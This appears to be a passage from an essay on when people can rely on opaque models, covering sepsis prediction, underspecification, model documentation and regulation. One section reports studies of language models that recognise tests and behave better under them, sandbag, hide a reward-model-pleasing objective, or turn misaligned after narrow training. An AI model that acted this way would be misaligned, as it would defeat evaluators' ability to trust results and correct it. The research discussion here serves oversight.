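Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best if it starts early. Epic, whose medical records software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The company reported AUCs of between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays, but only about 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed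 67% of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

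A later study measured how much the timing mattered. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers used the scores of 77,000 adults to measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it. It did so 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's scores apparently reflected doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered, so the model was most accurate when doctors no longer needed it.

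An explanation could have helped here. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version was a form of logistic regression and used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw antibiotics listed among the reasons for a high score would have realised that somebody already suspected an infection. Anyone who knew how Epic had defined the onset of sepsis could have guessed the same fault. But neither the list nor the definition would have shown how badly the model did without the clue that somebody suspected an infection. To learn that, the researchers had to discard the late scores and measure again.

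The model's performance also varied from place to place. Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of this version found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

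Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version reached 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. The new version was more reliable at every site, even though a large collection of trees is usually harder to follow than a logistic regression.

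A hospital still could not rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. With these settings, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. At Michigan, about 30% of patients who developed sepsis had no usable score before it began, because the model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour.

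The figures also depend on what researchers count as one prediction. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 come from treating each hospital stay as a single case. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis began within four hours, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.86 and only 2% to 4% of alerts were true. A nurse deciding whether to hurry to a bedside needs the per-score figures, but the per-stay figures may be enough for someone listing patients to watch. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using its first version.

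### Models with the same score

A test can also fail to distinguish a model that will work elsewhere from one that will not. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. The models did about equally well on cases held back from training. D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests on the models, using cases that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

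In one experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, 50 image classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was many times larger on pixelated ones. In another, the team trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease, and the models' performance differed far more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. The researchers call this problem underspecification, because the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many equally successful models will result.

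The experiments support Duede's argument against relying on past success alone. All 50 classifiers had the same developers, design and data, so a hospital could not learn from an account of their training which copy would work well on pixelated images, though it could learn which cameras were missing from the data and so which stress test to run. Explanations might reveal differences between the copies, but testing each copy on the new camera is more direct, because someone using explanations would have to notice the difference that mattered while the copies agreed on nearly every familiar image.

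In a related finding, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models that scored well on two benchmarks could still make confident predictions that depended on causally irrelevant features. The causal structure of both benchmarks was known in advance, but in medicine people often do not know which features are causally irrelevant.

### Sources of failure and their remedies

Grote and colleagues group threats to reliability by whether they arise during a model's development, during its use, or when an institution fits the model into its work. They divide the threats during use into changes in the world and peculiarities in what the model has learned. The world may change by itself, as when COVID-19 mutated and many early symptoms lost their predictive value, or it may change because the model is used, which they call performativity. The peculiarities include shortcuts, and weaknesses that an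 attacker can exploit, such as with the printed patch that made classifiers output "toaster".

Performativity can distort a validation study as well as a model. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. A hospital can avoid the problem by recording a model's scores without showing them to anyone. The hospitals in the study could not do this, because they already depended on the alerts.

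According to Grote and colleagues, making a model robust usually takes trial and error with several remedies, including outside data, knowledge of the field, explanation tools and retraining. Their case for using outside data is strong, since a test at a new hospital will expose a shortcut if the pattern behind it is missing there, though not if the shortcut works at every hospital, as the patient's position does in Oh and Jin's X-ray example. A successful external validation can also become outdated, because the patients or their treatment may change afterwards.

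Monitoring extends the record into actual use, but rare failures take a long time to show up. The Indian programme sampled about 400 images a quarter, which at a prevalence of 3.7% would include about 15 patients with severe disease. If the system recognised all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. After a full year without a miss, it could still be about 5%. Such a programme would quickly reveal a sharp decline in performance, but a modest one could go undetected for years. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly but recommend it for all medical algorithms.

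By the time monitoring reveals a failure, some patients have already been affected. Other methods try to identify an unfamiliar case before anyone acts on the output. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, propose one that works as follows:

1. It stores the training cases, along with the values they produce in chosen layers of the network.
2. For each new case, it looks in those layers for training cases within a set distance.
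3. If all these neighbours carry the label that the network has predicted, it reports "I know".
4. If some carry that label and others do not, it reports "I may know".
5. If a layer contains no neighbours, or no neighbour carries the predicted label, it reports "I don't know".

The method's output depends heavily on the distance chosen. If the distance is tiny, no case has neighbours and the method flags everything, while if it is huge, every case has neighbours with every label and the method returns "I may know" each time. Frequent warnings are also a burden, as in the Thai clinics, where the system refused a fifth of the images.

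A warning of this kind gives a doctor evidence about one output without explaining it, which answers the common complaint that test scores describe only the average case. But the method is designed to detect unusual inputs, and some failures involve ordinary ones. The pneumonia records contained many asthmatic patients who had survived, so a new asthmatic patient with a low risk score might well get the verdict "I know" because her features resemble theirs. The only difference is that the hospital plans to send her home. Someone who knew what the records left out could see the danger, but the method could not detect it from the records.

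### Models that can recognise a test

General-purpose models, such as large language models, are harder to validate. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can test a model trained on most of the internet on unseen data, and how to estimate its accuracy if its uses have no clear limits. These models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

A pneumonia model gives the same score to the same patient whether or not a researcher is watching, because its only input is the patient's features. A language model also receives the surrounding context, which may contain signs of a test, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. In 2025, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, and outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. In some experiments, the models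 also behaved better when they suspected one. In 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in a newer model.

Recognising a test does not by itself make the results misleading. A learner driver knows when she is taking her driving test, and her result is still informative if she drives the same way afterwards. The trouble starts when behaviour depends on the recognition. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never fails in those, but fails at a rate $q$ whenever it does not suspect a test. Its failure rate under test is then $(1-r)q$. If testers see no failures in $n$ independent tests, the rule of three gives

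$$q\le\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If the model recognises none of the tests, 1,000 clean results give a bound of 0.3%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound is 3%, because only about 100 of the tests were informative. If it recognises every test, clean results give no information about $q$, however many there are. Testers usually do not know $r$, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

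Regulators met a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company had installed software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Some developers publish reports on whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, and METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and would stay very low for future models within a specified scope. In March 2026, METR reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In October 2026, it assessed Anthropic's claim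 that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, it does not matter much whether it behaves well only when tested. Testers can also misjudge a model's abilities, since a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, but they do not have to assume anything about its aims in ordinary use. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. People will then depend more on evidence about how models behave, which test recognition undermines.

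Developers respond partly by making tests harder to tell from ordinary work, for example by building them from records of real use. They also look for internal activity that accompanies a model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it, and check whether the model behaves worse. But testers cannot let a model do real damage to find out whether it would, and suppressing internal activity may change more than the suspicion. Developers therefore also monitor models in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. METR, however, concluded from examples unavailable to the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

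The case for looking inside a model is stronger here than it was with the sepsis scores. Researchers could expose the sepsis model's fault by choosing different scores from the same records, but a language model will keep doing well on more tests of a kind it recognises. Explaining a single answer would not be enough. Testers have a reason to discount a result if the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but they learn little if it doesn't, because models have also used hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. Testers need to change the cues that reveal a test, or the model's internal response to those cues, and see whether its behaviour changes, as researchers did when they swapped the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

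## Whether training and scope can be known in practice

Researchers testing a language model can change its inputs or its internal activity, but a doctor usually has only the documents that came with a model. The argument for knowing how a model was trained and which cases it suits depends on two conditions: somebody wrote this down, and a reader can draw the right conclusions from it. Both are more likely to be met for a melanoma classifier than for a large language model.

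### What the documents should contain

Researchers adapted two of the standard documents from other industries. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet manufacturers supply with an electronic component. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short equivalent for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Companies and lawmakers have since added other kinds of document.

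| Document | Who writes it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who assembled a dataset | Why they collected the data, whom or what it covers, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits |
| Model card | The model's developer | Intended uses, training data, test data, results for separate groups, and known limitations |
| System card | The developer of a general-purpose model, usually at its release | Tests of the model's abilities and dangers, and the safeguards around it; there is no standard list |
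| Instructions for use | The provider of a product | Under EU law, the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, information about the data |

A dermatologist would have learned from a datasheet for the melanoma photographs that most of them showed white skin. To find out how much this mattered for her dark-skinned patients, she would have needed a model card with separate results for different skin types.

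### What developers write down

Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, encourages developers to add model cards but lets them decide what to write. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched the cards for each standard section.

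| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 32.7% of the training sections described the training data, which means that about a quarter of all cards did. Many developers filled the section with technical settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which readers need to tell which cases a model suits, were each missing from more than four in five cards.

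Lack of time can't fully explain the gaps in documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Downloads of those models then rose moderately. But the employee hadn't developed these models, and presumably could not record choices that the developers had never mentioned.

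Medical devices face stricter rules, but public information about them is also incomplete. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues read the summaries for 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied, and 81.6% omitted their age. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues examined nearly the same devices and found that 53.3% of the summaries omitted the size of the training sample and only 24% gave the device's sensitivity.

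The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a number missing from a summary may still be in its files. A doctor can rely on the agency's review, but she can't tell from most of these summaries whether her next patient resembles the people in the study.

For general-purpose models, the most detailed audit is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each specified piece of information it disclosed. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The 2024 average was 58, but Wan and colleagues had since replaced 55 indicators and tightened others, so part of the fall reflects a harder test.

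Five indicators cover basic properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight of the 13, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose this information. IBM scored full marks on all five, so at least some companies can disclose it.

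Every company published its permitted and prohibited uses. These lists state what the company allows, which differs from the model's scope in the sense that matters for reliance. A company can permit customers to use its model to summarise medical records even if it hasn't measured how accurately the model does so.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a share $o$ of the test questions was in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly from memory. If the reported score is $s$, its accuracy on new questions is

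$$a=\frac{s-o}{1-o}.$$

A score of 80% means an accuracy of 80% on new questions if there was no overlap, about 71% if the overlap was 30%, and 60% if it was 50%. A customer who doesn't know the overlap can't tell these cases apart.

The models that Wan and colleagues scored are now more than a year old. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is narrower, covering only what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, and it also finds uneven progress. It notes that developers increasingly share information in private. That may be enough for a regulator to assess a model, but it does not give hospitals access to the information.

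### What regulators ask for

London argued that people should validate a model for a specific decision and use it only for that decision. The FDA has adopted much the same idea under the name "context of use", which it defines in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This is draft guidance for companies that want to use a model's output as evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It sets out seven steps:

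1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and how far the answer will depend on it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible in this context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context.

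In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants, who will go home instead. The pneumonia models were meant to inform nearly the same decision. The FDA rates the risk as high because the model alone determines who goes home and a mistake could kill someone.

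In another example, a model checks photographs of vials to see whether each contains the right amount of an injectable drug. An error would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch by other means. Because less depends on the model, the FDA rates the risk as medium. If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the same model could need much more evidence.

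The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks how the developers built the model. For a high-risk use, it may ask a company to describe the training data and show that they are relevant and accurate, explain why it chose this kind of model, and report how the model performed in tests. This is close to what Ratti and Graves called Option C, and it doesn't require an explanation of each output.

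The FDA says its staff were already reviewing applications this way, but the guidance is not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), and it covers drugs, while medical devices have separate guidance.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). Providers will also have to supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use (RGPD, *Article 13*). These must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people and relevant information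 about the training and test data.

It is unclear whether Article 13 calls for post hoc explanations. "Interpret" might mean knowing why a system gave a score or knowing what the score means, for instance that a 50% risk was calculated from records to which developers had added extra sick patients. Providers must describe any features that help explain outputs, but only where applicable. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among several engineering practices that can help a provider comply. The article is most naturally read as calling mainly for knowledge of a system's purpose, performance and limits, with explanations as one aid among others.

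None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws regulate, and in the original Act it included medical devices. The same amendments simplify the documentation that smaller companies must produce, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

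### Models without a fixed purpose

A pneumonia model has one task, so its developer can say what it is for. People use a large language model to draft letters, write software and ask about their symptoms, and no developer could list every use in advance. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, describe a related difficulty for scientists. A scientist who relies on a small model often relies on one well-defined set of experimental data. But a general-purpose scientific model draws on the results of a huge number of experiments, by researchers who relied on each other's work, so it is hard to say exactly what a scientist who uses it is relying on.

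Defining a context of use solves part of this problem, because the user can do it even if the developer can't. A hospital might decide to use a language model only to draft discharge letters from notes written in English, with a doctor reading every letter before it goes out. The hospital can then test the model for that use on past notes from its own records, regardless of what else people do with the model. Since the notes were never public, the hospital can be fairly confident that the model didn't see them in training, whereas it couldn't be with a published benchmark.

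This works only while people keep to the context. A doctor who finds the letters reliable may start asking the same model about drug doses, and nothing stops her, whereas a pneumonia model cannot answer such a question. The developer may also replace the model with a new version. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a log of changes, so a hospital can at least learn when to repeat its test.

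If the hospital doesn't know what data the model was trained on, it can still measure how often the letters are wrong, but it has less idea of where to look for errors. If it knew that the model had seen few notes about newborn babies, it could test the model on more of those.

Regulators have not settled how to deal with such models. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes it, the paper rates a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposed approach "competency-based", which suggests a focus on what a device can show that it does well. By early November the agency had received hundreds of comments,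 according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content, which covers the main sources but not the individual documents. Even with complete disclosure, no one could read all the data. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to get through ten trillion words. People can search a collection of that size, but they have to know what they are looking for.

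### Predicting behaviour from training

The dermatologist expects her classifier to do best on photographs like those in its training data and to be less dependable on others. With language models, this rule of thumb can lead to the wrong conclusion.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the test put it in a very different situation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test too, but not its results in separate audits. Someone who read descriptions of the methods and judged them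 by their similarity to the test would probably have expected the direct method to work best.

Training can also have effects beyond those intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including the view that AIs should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. Training on a comparison dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, did not have this effect. A datasheet could truthfully describe both datasets as 6,000 examples of insecure code.

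Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' successes, since some training carries over and some doesn't. In each of these cases, the researchers found out which by testing the model afterwards. If the people who design the training can't reliably predict its effects, an outsider with a summary of it will not predict them any better.

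Knowing how a model was trained may still help people find out what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited other biases that it had encountered only in the documents.

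Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate. Three could examine the training data and the model's internal activity, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

The result suggests that outsiders who can only talk to a model may miss something important. It doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams had both the data and internal access, and only one team had neither. The data were also unusually helpful because they included documents that described the biases in plain language, which a team could find by searching for the right topic. Betley and colleagues' examples, by contrast, contained only code.

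Knowing how these models were trained is therefore mainly useful for deciding what to test, as it was in the pneumonia project. But it is a weaker guide here, because a doctor who knew how the pneumonia records came about could at least guess which patients were at risk, while nobody could have predicted from the insecure code that the model would start to recommend enslaving humanity.

### Usually right but easily wrong

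Behaviour this unpredictable might seem to rule out relying on language models at all, however well they do in tests. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues for a conclusion of this kind while granting that generative AI is usually right. Applied to AI as a source of information, the argument is:

1. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if the source could not easily be wrong.
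2. A source can be right nearly all the time and still easily be wrong.
3. Generative AI could easily be wrong, because it makes things up in surprising ways.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on generative AI, and someone whose only basis for a belief is that an AI produced it does not have knowledge.

Pritchard illustrates the second premise with a lottery ticket. Someone who believes her ticket has lost, just because the odds are long, is almost certainly right. But she doesn't know it, since she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a good newspaper, she does know, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers. Pritchard calls a belief safe if it could not easily have been false.

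To support the third premise, Pritchard points to hallucinations, such as references to articles that don't exist. When a user objects, the AI usually withdraws the false statement at once. Pritchard takes this to show that the AI was indifferent to whether the statement was true, rather than confused or lying.

The AI's safety depends on whether its outputs would stay correct if circumstances changed a little, not on its indifference to the truth. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, and Pritchard compares generative AI to one when arguing that it has no beliefs. People can still rely on a good thermometer because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been.

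How often a generative model goes wrong depends on the task. A model that invents legal references when a lawyer wants an obscure precedent might hardly ever make a mistake when it sorts letters by language. Pritchard's third premise treats generative AI as a single source, so it faces the generality problem that Goldman raised for reliabilism. People can also test for safety in a narrower use. If the hospital rewords its requests, reorders the notes and changes irrelevant details, and the discharge letters remain accurate, that is evidence that the letters could not easily have been wrong.

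Defenders of tested reliability can therefore accept much of what Pritchard says about safety. Pritchard's argument targets purely statistical reliability. Durán's propensity, which covers cases an algorithm has not yet processed, is already closer to safety. Pritchard mentions a 2015 paper by Orestis Palermos on whether a richer kind of reliability could imply safety, and is sceptical, but gives no argument.

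The first premise is also doubtful. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails at every jump, and says nobody would trust it. But a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse it, whether or not it nearly fails on the other jumps. Suppose one parachute nearly fails at every jump but fails only once in a million, while a second opens firmly unless it has a hidden defect, which one in a thousand have. A sensible jumper would take the first. If the second counted as safer, safety would be a poor guide to what people should rely on.

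It may be a better guide to knowledge. The lottery player has excellent grounds for thinking her ticket has lost, and most people would say she is justified in believing it, even if she doesn't know it. So Pritchard's argument could succeed as an account of knowledge and still leave open whether people can justifiably rely on a model's output.

### Checking the output

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check what it produces. Some checks are so good that the quality of the source hardly matters. Let $p$ be the share of a model's outputs that are right and $m$ the share of its wrong outputs that pass a check, and suppose that right outputs always pass. Then the share of passed outputs that are right is

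$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)m}.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and the check misses half of the errors, about 95% of the outputs that pass are right. If the check misses only one error in a thousand, 91% of the outputs that pass are right even if the model is right just 1% of the time. If no wrong output can pass, the model's accuracy, $p$, no longer matters. Someone relying on an output that has passed then doesn't need an explanation of it, an account of the model's training or a validation record.

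Mathematical proofs come closest to this. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used as an assumption. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input.

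OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked by Lean, a program for verifying proofs, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). An author, human or machine, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small component of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The kernel uses no information about who wrote the proof or how they thought of it, so the theorem would be no less certain if nobody ever understood how a model reached the idea.

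People who rely on the result still have to trust that the kernel and the computer running it work correctly. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and others have written independent checkers that can confirm its results. Authors can also leave gaps in a proof or add assumptions of their own, but Lean will list these on request.

A more serious risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what readers think. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A theorem about subtraction could therefore be correct in Lean and false as most people would read it. For the refutation, someone has to confirm that the formal definitions of 3-SAT, an algorithm and a step match the usual ones. This takes expertise, but the definitions are much shorter than the proof. Within days, researchers also published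 simpler proofs that people can follow without Lean.

Lean establishes only the statement it checks. A method that takes $2^{100\sqrt n}$ steps would also refute the hypothesis, but for $n$ below 10,000 it would be slower than trying every choice. Anyone using such a method to schedule flights would need separate evidence that it was fast enough.

Few outputs allow a check this strong, partly because one answer to a question can be easy to confirm and the opposite answer hard. If a model outputs a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, anyone can quickly test the values against the conditions. If it outputs that there is no solution, there may be no short way to confirm this. The same was true of Fok and Weld's maze.

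Most questions outside mathematics also lack a precise statement for a program to check. Engineers can prove that software meets a specification, but they have to write the specification first, and one for a good discharge letter would have to include everything a doctor might need to know about the patient. Lean can't confirm facts about the world either. A proof that a patient has melanoma would need premises about her skin, which someone would have to establish with a biopsy.

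Other checks are weaker but still useful. A lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, and a programmer can run the code that it writes. Researchers can test a suggested drug in a trial, as they did with baricitinib. In each case the person relies more on the check than on the model. To be useful, the check has to take less effort than doing the work without the model and come before the decision. A biopsy of a suspicious mole meets both conditions, since the model can help a dermatologist decide which moles to test.

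A risk score doesn't meet them. Suppose a model gives a pneumonia patient a 10% chance of dying, the hospital sends her home, and she recovers. The outcome comes too late to help with the decision, and it doesn't show that the score was right, because she would probably have recovered even if her risk had been 30%. Doctors can check such scores only over many patients, by counting how many of those with a score of 10% die. That count is a validation record, and to use it they have to know whether the next patient is like the ones they counted.

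## What is owed to people affected by a decision

Outcomes over many cases can show that a model's risk scores are accurate, but each person scored gets a single decision. She may accept that the model is accurate and still object to what someone did to her because of her score.

### A refused loan

Suppose Maria applies for a loan, and the lender's model gives her a 20% chance of defaulting. The lender has tested the model on thousands of recent borrowers from the same population, and about 20% of those with this score defaulted. The lender therefore has good grounds for believing the score, even if nobody can explain it.

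The lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $6,000 when one defaults. At a risk of $p$, its average profit in dollars is

$$1000(1-p)-6000p = 1000-7000p,$$

which is negative once $p$ is above one in seven, or about 14%. On people like Maria the lender would lose $400 each, so it refuses her.

The score alone doesn't justify the refusal. Of 100 people like Maria, 80 would have repaid, so the lender has no grounds for believing that she would default. The lender sets the cut-off based on its own gains and losses, without considering how the refusal affects Maria. If it earned $2,000 on each repaid loan, the cut-off would be 25% and Maria would get the loan with the same score.

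She might have other complaints too. The lender may have recorded her income wrongly, and a test on thousands of other borrowers would not reveal that error. Or the model may be accurate partly because it uses something the lender has no right to use. If divorced people default more often, a model that uses marital status may predict better, but US law forbids lenders to hold it against an applicant.

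### Why reliability is not enough

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable model can justify belief without an explanation. They compare it to an expert birdwatcher who recognises a flycatcher on sight but can't say exactly how. A misidentified flycatcher loses nothing, though, while a prisoner with a mistaken risk score may stay in jail. For decisions like that, they argue:

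1. Someone who acts on an opaque model's output has no justification for it except the model's reliability.
2. A decision with serious consequences for other people is morally justified only if they can contest it and hold somebody accountable for it.
3. A model's reliability gives them neither of these.
4. So reliability does not morally justify such a decision.

The conclusion seems right, but Smart and colleagues partly blame the wrong feature when they say that a prisoner cannot offer extenuating circumstances to the model because it is opaque. A simple scorecard that adds points for youth and previous convictions would ignore those circumstances just as completely, although anyone could read it. The prisoner needs a person who can listen and has the authority to change the decision. Smart and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind, a moral "wrapper" of carefully tested human procedures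 around the model, and an opaque model could have one. Their argument therefore shows that reliability is not enough to justify imposing a decision, but it does not show that an explanation of the output is necessary.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a person affected by a decision has a right to normative reasons, which count in favour of an act. They distinguish these from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but not a good normative one, because he could see his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Post hoc explanations are meant to provide motivating reasons but, according to Babic and colleagues, fail to do so.

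One of their examples is a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that slightly lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood it perfectly would still have a complaint. They also point to American appeals courts, where judges review the reasons a trial judge gave and don't try to find out what actually led her to the decision.

The court comparison has an exception, which they mention in a note. An appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Discrimination is a similar exception, and a much more common complaint. If Maria's lender can give good reasons for refusing people with her income, but would have accepted her if she had been married, those reasons don't answer her complaint. She has to know what the decision depended on.

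### Whether there is a right to an explanation

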